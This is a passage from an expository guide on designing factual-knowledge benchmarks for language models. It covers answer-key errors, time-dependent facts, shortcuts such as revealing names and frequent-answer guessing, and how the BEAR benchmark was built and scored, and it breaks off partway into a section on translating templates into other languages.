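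Most of the rewording clarified ambiguous questions such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could be about several places or organisations. Other questions had disputed answers, such as which country a cape in Crimea belongs to. The accuracy of the facts varied by relation. Every river mouth the researchers checked was correct, but for the countries of capes, islands, lakes and mountains, the share of correct answers ranged from 75% to 100%.

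Neither study measured how often a model gives a true answer that is missing from the answer key. A builder can estimate this by checking a random sample of the "wrong" answers by hand. If a model scores 60% and 15 of 100 sampled errors are actually correct, its true score is probably about 66%. Each model in a comparison needs its own check, since a stronger model may give more of the missing true answers. The correction would be much larger for ConceptNet, whose questions are far more open-ended.

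### Facts that change

Some reference answers are out of date. Roku, a maker of streaming devices, moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that Wikidata still listed Los Gatos. A model that answered San Jose would be marked wrong.

When Wikidata records start and end dates as qualifiers, a builder can ask about a particular year. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, used these dates to build TempLAMA:

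1. From a snapshot of November 2020, they took the 482,000 facts with a start or end date after 2010 whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages.
2. They looked for subjects whose object had changed, and kept the nine relations with the most such subjects. These include sports team, employer, political party and head of government.
3. They wrote one template per relation and filled it with the 1,000 most frequent subjects.
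4. They made a separate question for each year in which a fact held. If two objects overlapped in a year, both counted as correct.

This produced 50,310 questions for 2010 to 2020. The answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

TempLAMA also uses F1, which scores each answer by the words it shares with the key. "Liverpool" reasonably gets partial credit when the key is "Liverpool F.C.", but "Manchester City" gets 50% when the key is "Manchester United", even though it is the wrong club.

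Dhingra and colleagues trained two versions of T5, a model that can fill a blank with several tokens, on news from 2010 to 2018. One version saw the year at the start of each text and the other did not. Their F1 scores were close:

| Training | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without years | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| With years | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The version without years tended to give whichever name was most prominent in the news. It named Theresa May as Britain's head of government in 2011, while the version with years correctly named David Cameron. Neither could predict changes after 2018, so both versions' correct answers for 2019 and 2020 were facts that had stayed the same.

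TempLAMA's answer keys depend on the quality of Wikidata's dates. If a fact had no start date, Dhingra and colleagues assumed it had been true since 2010, so a coach who took over in 2017 could be marked correct for the seven years before that. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that TempLAMA may overestimate how well models handle dates, because it covers a short period that models are biased toward.

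*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) extends TempLAMA by pairing each dated question with an old version of the subject's Wikipedia page. For example, a question about LeBron James's team in 2014 is paired with the earliest version of his page from 2015. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scores the answer and its dates separately, then counts how often both are right. This can reveal when a model names the right person but gives the wrong term of office.

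A multiple-choice test can also miss outdated answers that a model would give when asked directly. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark built from dated reports by the World Health Organization and two cloud-computing services. Accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. Models often gave an outdated answer in their own words but chose the current one from a list of options.

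When a relation's answers change over time, a builder has to either date the question or exclude the relation. *BEAR* excludes relations such as place of residence, because an undated answer key would favour models whose training text comes from the same period as the key. Exclusion is the better choice for a general benchmark that people will use for years, though it removes questions about jobs, offices held and sports teams.

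Adding a year to the question ("In 2012, Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___") lets a benchmark keep those relations, but it requires reliable start and end dates and a rule for years with two answers. For 2018, when Ronaldo changed clubs, both Real Madrid and Juventus are correct. A wrong answer is also harder to interpret, since the model may know every club he played for but not the years. Builders who want to test jobs or offices should include a year in each question and leave out any fact without a start date.

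## Does a right answer show that the fact was memorised?

A right answer does not show that a model memorised the fact, because the model could have reached it in other ways. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may be recalling a fact it learned from text about her, inferring the answer from her Swedish-sounding name without having learned her birthplace, or guessing "Sweden" because it often follows "was born in".

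A model can answer correctly by inference or guessing, without having memorised the fact. The strictest test is to delete the fact from the training text, retrain the model and see whether it still answers correctly. This is too expensive for most benchmarks, so researchers usually look for questions where inference or guessing would give a different answer from recall.

### Names that give the answer away

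A model can answer correctly by relying on how a name sounds, without having memorised the fact. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates this with BERT-base's answers about which languages actors spoke. The model correctly answered "French" for Jean Marais, but Jean is a typical French name. It answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also answered "Albanian" for Orane Demazis, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane, all of them French-speaking actors.

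To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues made LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") by applying two filters to LAMA's Google-RE and T-REx questions. One deletes a question if the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12% of the facts overall, but 81% of those about manufacturers.

The other filter removes questions whose answers BERT can guess from a person's name. For each part of the name, BERT completes a sentence like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer to the original question is among BERT's top three tokens, the filter deletes the question. This removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language. The table gives P@1 in percent.

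| Model | All questions | Answer not in the name | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base, with a vector instead of the name | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

BERT-base lost nine points, nearly a third of its score. It may have known some of those answers, since a model can know who makes the Fiat Multipla even though the name contains the answer. But the version in the last row, which receives a vector learned from Wikipedia for each subject instead of its name, lost only about a point. If the deleted questions had been easier for some other reason, such as more famous subjects, that version should have lost more, so the names probably explain most of BERT's drop.

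The filter for people relies on BERT's own associations, so anyone testing another model should run it again with that model. Neither filter catches subtler clues in the names of things other than people.

### Answers that fit the usual pattern

In LAMA's continent relation, "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the questions. If $n_o$ of a relation's $n$ questions have the answer $o$, then always giving the most common answer scores

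$$G = \max_o \frac{n_o}{n}$$

Always guessing the most common continent would score 72% here, compared with 14% if all seven continents were equally common. A model that scored 80% would be eight points ahead of that constant guess, or 29% of the way from it to a perfect score.

A model has no access to the answer key, so it benefits from this only if the answers it gives most often are also common in the test. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by building WIKI-UNI, a test with LAMA's 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. They tested BERT-large on WIKI-UNI and on LAMA's T-REx questions. The figures are percentages averaged over relations.

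| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the most common correct answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Questions with one of the five most common correct answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Questions to which BERT-large gave one of its five favourite answers | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| P@1 | 30.4 | 16.5 |

On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large answered 52.2% of the questions with one of its five most frequent answers. Any five answers can be right for at most 7.8% of the questions, so for at least 44% of all questions, BERT-large gave one of these five answers and was wrong.

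Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that a question became "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probability of each answer for the second blank. For more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with how often BERT-large gave each answer on WIKI-UNI when the subject was included. They conclude that good scores on LAMA mainly reflect how well the answers a template tends to produce match the test's answers, and not an ability to retrieve facts.

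BERT-large did better on the balanced test than this suggests. It beat the constant guess by about eight points on LAMA but by about 15 on WIKI-UNI, where its score was nearly ten times the guess's. It must have used some information about the subjects, although this could have come from their names. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of WIKI-UNI's questions contain their own answer. The fall from 30.4 to 16.5 is also hard to interpret, because a balanced test has more rare answers, which are probably harder.

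The evidence about templates is stronger. For the city where someone worked, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3. The second template describes the wrong relation, but the cities BERT predicts after those words are closer to LAMA's most common answers. The KL divergence between the predictions and the answers, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they match, was 19.1 for the first template and 2.2 for the second.

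Ten solved examples also raised BERT-large's score on LAMA, to 36.2, but did not make it better at choosing between answers of the same type. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up the ranking for 33% of the questions and down for 31%, so the examples mostly showed the model what type of answer to give.

Balancing the answers, as *BEAR* does, removes most of the benefit of always guessing the same answer. A builder who needs to keep the questions that balancing would discard can instead record each model's answer with the subject hidden, then report a separate score for the questions on which that answer is wrong.

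### How far association alone can go

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, answered the T-REx questions with a much simpler tool than BERT. The program fastText gives each token one fixed vector, which it learns from the surrounding words in Wikipedia. For a subject with vector $e_s$, they picked the candidate $c$ whose vector $e_c$ points in the most similar direction:

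$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \cos(e_s, e_c)$$

The candidate list $C$ contains all the objects of the relation, and BERT had to choose from the same list. This list is the only information fastText gets about the relation. If the lists for birthplaces and places of death were the same, fastText would give the same answer to both questions.

| Method | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 22.0 | 23.7 |
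| BERT-base | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| fastText, 30,000 tokens | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| fastText, 1,000,000 tokens | 41.2 | 33.4 |

With a large enough vocabulary, fastText did slightly better than BERT. It also depended less on common answers. When Dufter and colleagues left out the questions with the most common answer, BERT's score fell to 35.7 and fastText's rose to 42.5.

A model can therefore score about 40% on this test without understanding the relation, though it still needs learned associations. FastText, for example, had to learn from Wikipedia that Paris goes with France. Once the candidate list allows only countries, France is an obvious choice for Paris, so the model has much less need to understand the relation. Dufter and colleagues acknowledge that working out the right type of answer without a list is much harder for word vectors, and that BERT is good at it.

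Harder wrong options make association less useful. If the options for Dante's birthplace include Ravenna, where he died, associating him with Italy isn't enough to pick the right one. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used such options in a test of 500 facts. The options for a capital included the country's largest other city, and those for an Iranian's birthplace included other major Iranian cities. Models scored much lower with these options than with options drawn at random from the same relation.

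### Adding "not" or a misleading word

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) negated LAMA's questions by inserting "not". BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly".

They also put a misleading word before questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. After "Talk?", it completed "Birds can ___" with "talk", and after "Microsoft?", it named Microsoft as the owner of Lexus. In the table, a "tempting" word is a wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly for the original question.

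| Questions | Same first answer with "not" | Points lost after a random word | Points lost after a tempting word |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, 1-to-1 | 22.7% | 12.7 | 30.1 |
| T-REx, N-to-1 | 45.0% | 22.1 | 59.9 |
| T-REx, N-to-M | 54.2% | 26.6 | 58.7 |
| ConceptNet | 31.3% | 52.1 | 82.9 |

The results for "not" show that BERT-large often ignored a word that reverses a sentence's meaning, but not that it had failed to store the original fact. If anything, "fly" is the answer to expect from a model that strongly links birds with flying. Negated questions are also hard to answer sensibly, because "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of ___" has thousands of true completions and the model cannot decline to answer.

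BERT can memorise negated sentences if it sees them in training. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT model on artificial sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training text, but only about 20% of new ones that followed the same patterns. Kassner and Schütze suspect that the original BERT does badly on real negated questions partly because negated sentences are rare in its training text.

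If one misleading word in the prompt can easily change a model's right answer, the model's preference for that answer was weak, whether it recalled the answer or guessed it. The word does not erase a stored fact, since the model answers correctly without it.

### Does accuracy follow the training text?

If models recall facts, they should do better on facts that appear more often in their training text. In the original LAMA study, Petroni and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between success and how often the object occurred, and none with how often the subject did, but they counted the two separately. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those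 with around 10,000.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts don't make questions inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing them significantly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed it little on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

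This is good evidence that the documents caused the right answers, although not all of them stated the fact. In a hand-checked sample of 300, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. The deletions therefore also removed a lot of related text, including clues that could help a model infer the answer.

Many companies keep their training text secret, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as a substitute for how often a subject appears in that text. Their benchmark, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples in 16 relations. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, so size made little difference.

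The pattern also varied by relation. Accuracy on film directors rose with popularity, as expected if the models were recalling facts. Accuracy on countries was high at every level of popularity, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that the models used clues in the names. With a much stronger model, uniformly high accuracy could instead mean that the model knows nearly all the facts, so the test is informative only where the model still makes mistakes.

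Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, estimated how often models succeed without seeing a fact. They trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contain both the subject and the object of each *BEAR* fact. A small GPT-2 model got 83.4% of the facts with at least 1,024 such sentences right, and 26.2% of the others. The chance of a right answer after $x$ matching sentences roughly follows the curve

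$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.084 for this model. That gives 40% for 100 sentences, 28% for ten and 12% for none. Random guessing scores 4.7% on *BEAR*, so the 12% probably includes some inference or better-than-random guessing. It may also include recall, because the count misses facts spread over two sentences, such as one that names Dante and another that says "he was born in Florence".

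Frequency cannot show whether a model learned the relation or only that two names go together. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate these possibilities without retraining, by comparing closely matched cases. For BERT-base, they estimated three effects:

| Property of the training text | Effect on BERT-base's predictions |
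|---|---|
| It contains the exact sentence | 3.0 points |
| The object is the one that appears most with the template's wording | 12.4 points |
| The object is the one that appears most with the subject | 18.5 points |

The last comparison includes sentences with a different meaning, such as "[X] is mistakenly believed to be in [Y]", so part of the effect comes from the model ignoring the wording. Some of the effect could still be recall, because the object that appears most often with a subject is frequently the right answer. The estimates also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the text and the predictions.

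Studies from 2026 mostly support a link between frequency and accuracy. In *NanoKnow* (2026), an open model called nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in documents with invented ones and found no clear relationship between the frequency of the original names and the accuracy OLMo 3 7B lost. But the model was given the document, so this mainly tested reasoning about a text.

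Counting also becomes unreliable for the rarest names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out names with a count of zero, because the counting software may have missed them. This is sensible, but it removes the questions where a right answer would most clearly be a guess. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids the problem by using events from after OLMo 2's release as its unseen facts.

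The most direct test is to remove a fact from the training data and retrain the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to *BEAR*, attributing a fact to the removed sentences if the full model ranks the true answer first and the retrained model does not. It also cites two other 2026 studies, by Nadkarni et al. and Cohen et al., in which removing or anonymising names suppressed the learning of facts. However, Nadkarni et al. found that sentences naming both the subject and the object did not fully explain what the model had learned. Oji and colleagues also found that deleting those sentences left some trace of the fact, so they tried deleting every sentence that mentioned the subject as well.

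### Recall and guesswork inside the network

Saynova and colleagues looked for differences in how a network processes the three kinds of answer. They collected separate examples of each for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

- For recall, the answer had to be correct, stable across paraphrases and free of known clues in the name or template. The subject also needed enough Wikipedia page views for the model to have probably memorised the fact.
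- For inference, they used invented people, about whom the model cannot have memorised anything.
- For guesses, they used answers of the right type that did not hold up across paraphrases.

They then disrupted the network's representation of the subject, which made its answer less probable, and restored one part at a time to see where the probability recovered. The most important parts were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name for recall, and in the late layers at the end of the question for guesses. Inference had no clear peak.

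A small classifier used these measurements to distinguish the three kinds of answer from each other and from ordinary text. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. This is promising, but the labels depend on page views and on filters that Saynova and colleagues describe as leaky. The classifier may also have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, since the inference examples used invented people and the recall examples did not.

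A correct answer may not mean that the model recalled the fact. GPT-2 XL gets 1,209 facts right in CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study where models store facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on clues, and that another 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts. When they mixed these two kinds of answer with recall in equal parts, the average looked much like recall, even though recall made up only a third of the examples.

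### When a wrong answer hides a stored fact

A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) scores candidate answers in two ways, from a model's internal state and from its output. Across three models, the internal scores showed on average 40% more knowledge in relative terms, so a result of 50% from the output would correspond to about 70% from the internal state. But the internal scores only have to rank right answers above wrong ones, so inference as well as memorisation could raise the result.

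*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the original source text up to the missing object. A model that fails on a short question but completes this passage may have stored the fact without being able to retrieve it from the question. The longer text makes recall easier, but it may also contain clues to the answer.

A model that guesses from Enrico Fermi's name that he was born in Italy has learned something true about Italian names, and Elazar and colleagues accept such a guess as reasonable for a fact that was not in the training text. The guess is useful to anyone who wants a likely answer, but it isn't knowledge of Fermi, so a benchmark that counts it as such will overestimate how many facts the model has stored.

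### When to call a fact memorised

No single control rules out every shortcut, except perhaps retraining.

| Control | What it makes less likely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Remove questions with revealing names | Inference from the name | Guessing a common answer |
| Balance the answers | Success by constant guessing | Inference from the name |
| Hide the subject and compare answers | Answers that ignore the subject | Inference from the name |
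| Use closely related wrong options | Success by loose association | A lucky choice |
| Compare frequent and rare facts | A score that comes only from guessing | Learning that two names go together |
| Remove the fact and retrain | All routes except recall | Recall from indirect mentions that the removal missed |

The best evidence that a model memorised a fact is that it answers correctly when the fact is in its training text and fails when retrained without it. But a single answer can change by chance between training runs, so this evidence is more reliable for a group of facts than for one.

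For a model that nobody outside the company can retrain, a builder can estimate the share of memorised facts by adding questions about facts that the model cannot have seen. Suppose it gets a share $a$ of the ordinary questions right and a share $g$ of the unseen ones. If it guesses equally well on both sets whenever it has not memorised the answer, then the memorised share is

$$m = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

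With scores of 60% and 25%, this gives 47%. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the two sets match. They should have the same relations, similar names and a similar mix of answers. The estimate also counts only the facts the model can retrieve from these questions, so the model could have stored more.

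## How do the steps fit together in one benchmark?

Some precautions against lucky guesses, such as balancing the answers and removing names that give them away, have to be built into a benchmark. Jacek Wiland, Max Ploner and Alan Akbik took both precautions in *BEAR*, and they explain most of their choices, so *BEAR* is a good example to trace from raw data to published test.

They wanted every answer to a relation to be equally common, each question to have one right answer, the relations to be about the same size, and a model to be able to learn the facts from text other than Wikipedia. LAMA falls short on the last point. Many subjects in its continent relation are tiny islands near Antarctica, such as Umber Island, which few texts outside an encyclopedia mention.

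### Choosing the relations

Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations, which Kalo and Fichtel had selected from 1,493. Two of the researchers went through the list independently, discussed every disagreement, and kept 78. These were the most common reasons for dropping a relation:

| Reason | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Too few objects have enough subjects | A relation where nearly all subjects share two objects | The builder can't balance the answers |
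| The facts change | Place of residence | Models trained on text from the same period as the key have an advantage |
| Wikidata's lists are incomplete | Made from material | Correct answers count as errors |
| The relation is too broad | Country, which covers ships, events and websites | No template suits all the subjects |

This step took two people's time and removed two thirds of the relations, but no later step could have repaired most of these faults.

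### Choosing the facts

The facts come from the Wikidata dump of 3 January 2022. The researchers narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They removed entities without an English label, because a question needs a name.
2. They removed subjects whose names give away the answer, such as the Apple Watch in a question about its manufacturer. A program looked for shared words and similar spellings.
3. They had GPT-4 flag answers that didn't fit the rest. For example, most answers to "head of government" are people, but a few are job titles such as "president". The researchers decided each case themselves.
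4. They sampled the remaining facts so that each answer to a relation occurred equally often, preferring entities with Wikipedia articles in several languages.

The name filter catches only similar spellings, so a model can still guess the answer from a name's origin. Asked where Kazım Ayvaz died, Llama 2 13B chose Turkey. He was a Turkish Olympic medallist, but he died in Sweden.

The four steps produced 40,916 questions. Scoring a model with 6.7 billion parameters on them took about 14 hours on a data-centre graphics card, so the researchers made a smaller standard version with at most 25 answers and about 150 questions per N-to-1 relation. They dropped entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, or about 100 a month. They then reviewed the rest by hand and took the subjects with the most views. For 1-to-1 relations, they instead drew up to 60 facts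 at random. Eighteen relations could not meet these requirements, which left 60.

### Writing the templates

Each relation has three templates. The researchers took some from LAMA, had GPT-4 write more, and picked the ones that best suited their subjects and answers. GPT-4 then checked the grammar of each template using five random facts. This check also exposed some problems in the facts.

Five facts are too few to catch every problem. One finished sentence is "Gary Trent Jr. was educated at the Duke University". The word "the" fits "University of Washington", which Llama 2 13B ranked first, but not the correct answer, "Duke University", which it ranked second. The grammar may have contributed to the error.

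Template wording still affects scores. BERT-base scored 63% and 65% with two of the templates for "capital of", but 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". The Llama 2 models showed no such drop. Averaging over three templates reduces the effect of one bad template but doesn't remove it.

### A balanced sample by hand

The continent relation shows how balancing works. Suppose a builder uses five continents as the possible answers and starts from a list of countries. South Africa has to go because its name contains the answer, and so do Egypt and Turkey because each lies on two continents. South America has only 12 sovereign countries, so the sample can have at most 12 per continent, however many African countries are available. This one has six:

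| Answer | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Africa | Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia |
| Asia | Bhutan, Japan, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Europe | Austria, Belgium, Hungary, Ireland, Poland, Sweden |
| North America | Canada, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico |
| South America | Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay |

Random guessing among five options scores 20% on average, or six of the 30 questions. Always answering "Africa" also gets six right. With $k$ equally common answers, any constant guess scores $1/k$, the same as chance.

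Suppose the builder had drawn 30 countries without balancing and got 18 from Africa, six from Asia, three from Europe, two from North America and one from South America (invented numbers). The table compares the expected scores of several strategies on the two samples. The last two rows describe models that know a third of the answers for each continent and give the same answer to all the remaining questions.

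| Strategy | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 20% | 20% |
| Always answer "Africa" | 20% | 60% |
| Know a third, otherwise answer "Africa" | 47% | 73% |
| Know a third, otherwise answer "Europe" | 47% | 40% |

The last two models have the same amount of knowledge, and they score the same on the balanced sample. On the skewed sample, their scores differ by 33 points because one of them happens to favour the most common answer. The chance score is 20% on both samples, so a builder who reports only the chance score would not notice the problem.

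Besides discarding facts, balancing samples continents at different rates. The sample includes half of South America's countries but only about a ninth of Africa's, so the score doesn't estimate the share of all countries that a model can place.

It also makes a model's bias towards particular answers easy to see. The continent relation in *BEAR* has six equally common answers, so a perfect model would choose each of them equally often. Ploner and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base was biased towards South America and Antarctica and got 45% of the questions right, while GPT-2 was biased towards Europe and got 62% right. Mistral 7B got 98% right, although its bias towards Europe was even stronger than GPT-2's when the subject was an uninformative phrase such as "the region". A model can therefore have a strong default answer and still answer almost all the questions correctly.

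### The finished test and its scores

| | Standard version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,731 | 40,916 |
| 1-to-1 relations | 14 | 14 |
| N-to-1 relations | 46 | 64 |
| Average questions per N-to-1 relation | 149.8 | 596.9 |
| Random guessing | 4.7% | 2.5% |

The 4.7% score for random guessing is an average over questions with different numbers of options. The 1-to-1 relations have 60 options each, so random guessing scores 1.7% on them. The N-to-1 relations have about 23 on average, and random guessing scores 5.1%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which extends the test to five templates per relation, gives the average number of options for N-to-1 relations as 6.5, but that is the number of questions per answer. With 6.5 options, random guessing would score about 15%.

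Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models by ranking complete sentences. The scores below, from 2024, are percentages averaged over the three templates. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these models.

| Model | Parameters | Standard | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 66.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 65.4 | 41.0 |
| OPT 30B | 30 billion | 47.9 | 25.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 26.2 | 12.9 |
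| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 21.5 | 11.1 |
| BERT-large (cased) | 335 million | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 19.0 | 9.1 |
| BERT-base (cased) | 109 million | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 small | 137 million | 13.5 | 6.4 |

Within each family, larger models scored higher, though BERT-large beat BERT-base by only 1.5 points. Across families, the larger model did not always win, and Mistral 7B easily beat the older OPT 30B. Masked models did slightly better than causal models of similar size, and the researchers suggest that learning from the words on both sides of a missing word may help with facts. However, the models also differ in their training text, and BERT trained largely on Wikipedia, so this result is weak evidence about the two designs.

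To check that the test measures what a model has learned from general text, the researchers also ran BioGPT, which has GPT-2's design but was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. It scored 10.8% and its larger version 13.6%, well below GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL. Both scores are still above chance, possibly because some answers can be learned from the biomedical text and others can be inferred from names or guessed.

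Scores for single relations are much less precise than the overall score. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of error from sampling is about one point on all 7,731 questions, but about eight points on a relation with 150 questions.

### The comparison with LAMA

Wiland and colleagues also compared the test with LAMA's T-REx questions, using the same templates and scoring method for the relations that both contain. Models scored lower on the new questions, and their scores were closer together. BERT-base did very well on T-REx's questions about manufacturers but much worse on the new ones, as one would expect, since most of LAMA's manufacturer questions contain their own answer.

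The researchers attribute the lower scores to balancing the answers and removing revealing names. They add that LAMA may favour models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT, over models such as GPT-2, which would explain the smaller differences.

Ploner and colleagues report that BERT-base scored 40.5% on T-REx and 18.4% on *BEAR* when they ranked sentences for both. These figures cover all the relations in each test, so part of the gap could come from the choice of relations. The number of options probably doesn't explain the gap, because random guessing scores roughly 4% on T-REx when scored this way.

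The researchers checked 100 random facts from each test against other sources and confirmed 96% for the large version of the new test and 97% for T-REx. About 11% of the new questions had more than one correct answer, compared with 35% in T-REx. That comparison is a little unfair to T-REx, because the researchers counted any correct word in BERT's vocabulary there, but only the listed options in their own test.

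If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a perfect model chooses a different answer from the key on half of the 11% of items with more than one correct answer, it will score only about 90%. It would probably score higher on the standard version, which went through more checks. Even so, Llama 2 13B lost a point on the sentence "Ronaldo represents Portugal" because the answer key refers to the Brazilian footballer of the same name.

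### What the design gives up

Allowing only one right answer per question rules out facts such as which countries border Germany. A builder who wants to keep them has to define each relation precisely. In a 2026 shared task at AKBC, a conference on building knowledge bases automatically, the goal is to list all the countries that share a land border with a given country. The definition excludes sea borders and disputed statements, and the right answer for an island country with no land border is an empty list.

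The large version still includes some relations that often have several answers. A copy of the data on Hugging Face lists occupation (P106) and languages spoken (P1412) among its relations. In one set of questions, apparently about fields of work, the answer for Rick Perry is "agriculture". He was once Texas's agriculture commissioner but is better known as its governor, so "politics" would be at least as good an answer if it is among the options.

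Some changing facts also remained after the removal step. The same list includes head of government (P6), position held (P39) and employer (P108). One employer question has the answer "Mary Lou Williams works for Duke University", although Williams, a jazz pianist, died in 1981.

Unlike KAMEL, the test has no numbers or dates. This makes it easier to list plausible options, but it leaves out facts such as dates of birth, on which older models did especially badly.

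Preferring well-known entities raises scores. From the standard version to the large version, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 67.0% to 41.2% on N-to-1 relations, but only from 66.5% to 54.3% on 1-to-1 relations. Questions of both kinds have more options in the large version, but only the N-to-1 questions in the standard version are about the most viewed subjects. Popularity probably explains part of the larger fall on N-to-1 relations, although the large version also has 18 more of these relations.

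Facts about popular subjects can still be uncommon in text. Sindlinger and colleagues found at least ten English Wikipedia sentences mentioning both the subject and the object for only 3,221 of the 7,731 facts. The standard version is therefore still a fairly hard test for small models.

### What to publish with a benchmark

Other researchers can check or rebuild a benchmark only if its builder publishes enough detail. *BetterBench* (2024), a general guide to benchmark quality, recommends documenting how the builder made the test and what its limitations are. For a test made from triples, the release should include:

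- The date of the Wikidata snapshot or the version of ConceptNet.
- The full text of every query, or the script that filtered the dump, with all its thresholds. It should also include a record of facts that people removed by hand, because nobody can reproduce those decisions from the code.
- The Q-numbers and P-numbers of all subjects, objects and relations. The files for Ploner and colleagues' software have these, but the fields listed on the *BEAR Dataset* page include only the names of subjects and objects. A reader of that version can't tell which Ronaldo a question means.
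- Every template and every list of possible answers. A change to either can change the scores.
- The scoring rule, including how it combines templates. GPT-2 small scores 15.0% with the first template in an example on the LM Pub Quiz website, 13.5% on average over all three, and 7.1% when Sindlinger and colleagues require it to be right with all three.
- The version of the data and of the scoring program behind each result, as *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) recommends for its own benchmark of reasoning about dates and times.
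- The model's answer to each question and the software environment. A checklist in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) asks for detailed results and the environment, and both are just as useful here.
- A licence. *BEAR* uses CC BY-SA 4.0, which allows anyone to reuse and change the data if they credit the source and share their version on the same terms. Wikidata places no conditions on the reuse of its facts, but ConceptNet's licence has similar terms to *BEAR*'s, so a builder who uses ConceptNet has less choice.

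## How are the questions carried into other languages and fields?

*BEAR*'s templates are English sentences, and in English almost any name fits into a slot without changing the words around it. In many other languages, the surrounding words or the name itself must change. The French for "in" is "à" before Cyprus, "au" before Mexico and "en" before India, so a single French template for "[X] was created in [Y]" will be wrong for many of its answers. In Russian, "was born" must agree with the person's gender, and the name of the city takes a different ending after "in". If a builder translates each template once and inserts names, some questions will be ungrammatical, and a low score may reflect the bad grammar more than missing knowledge.

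### Templates that agree with their names

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this in X-FACTR by writing grammatical instructions into the templates. This is their Russian template for "[X] was born in [Y]":

> [X.Nom] [родился; X=MASC | родилась; X=FEM | родилось; X=NEUT] в [Y.Ess].

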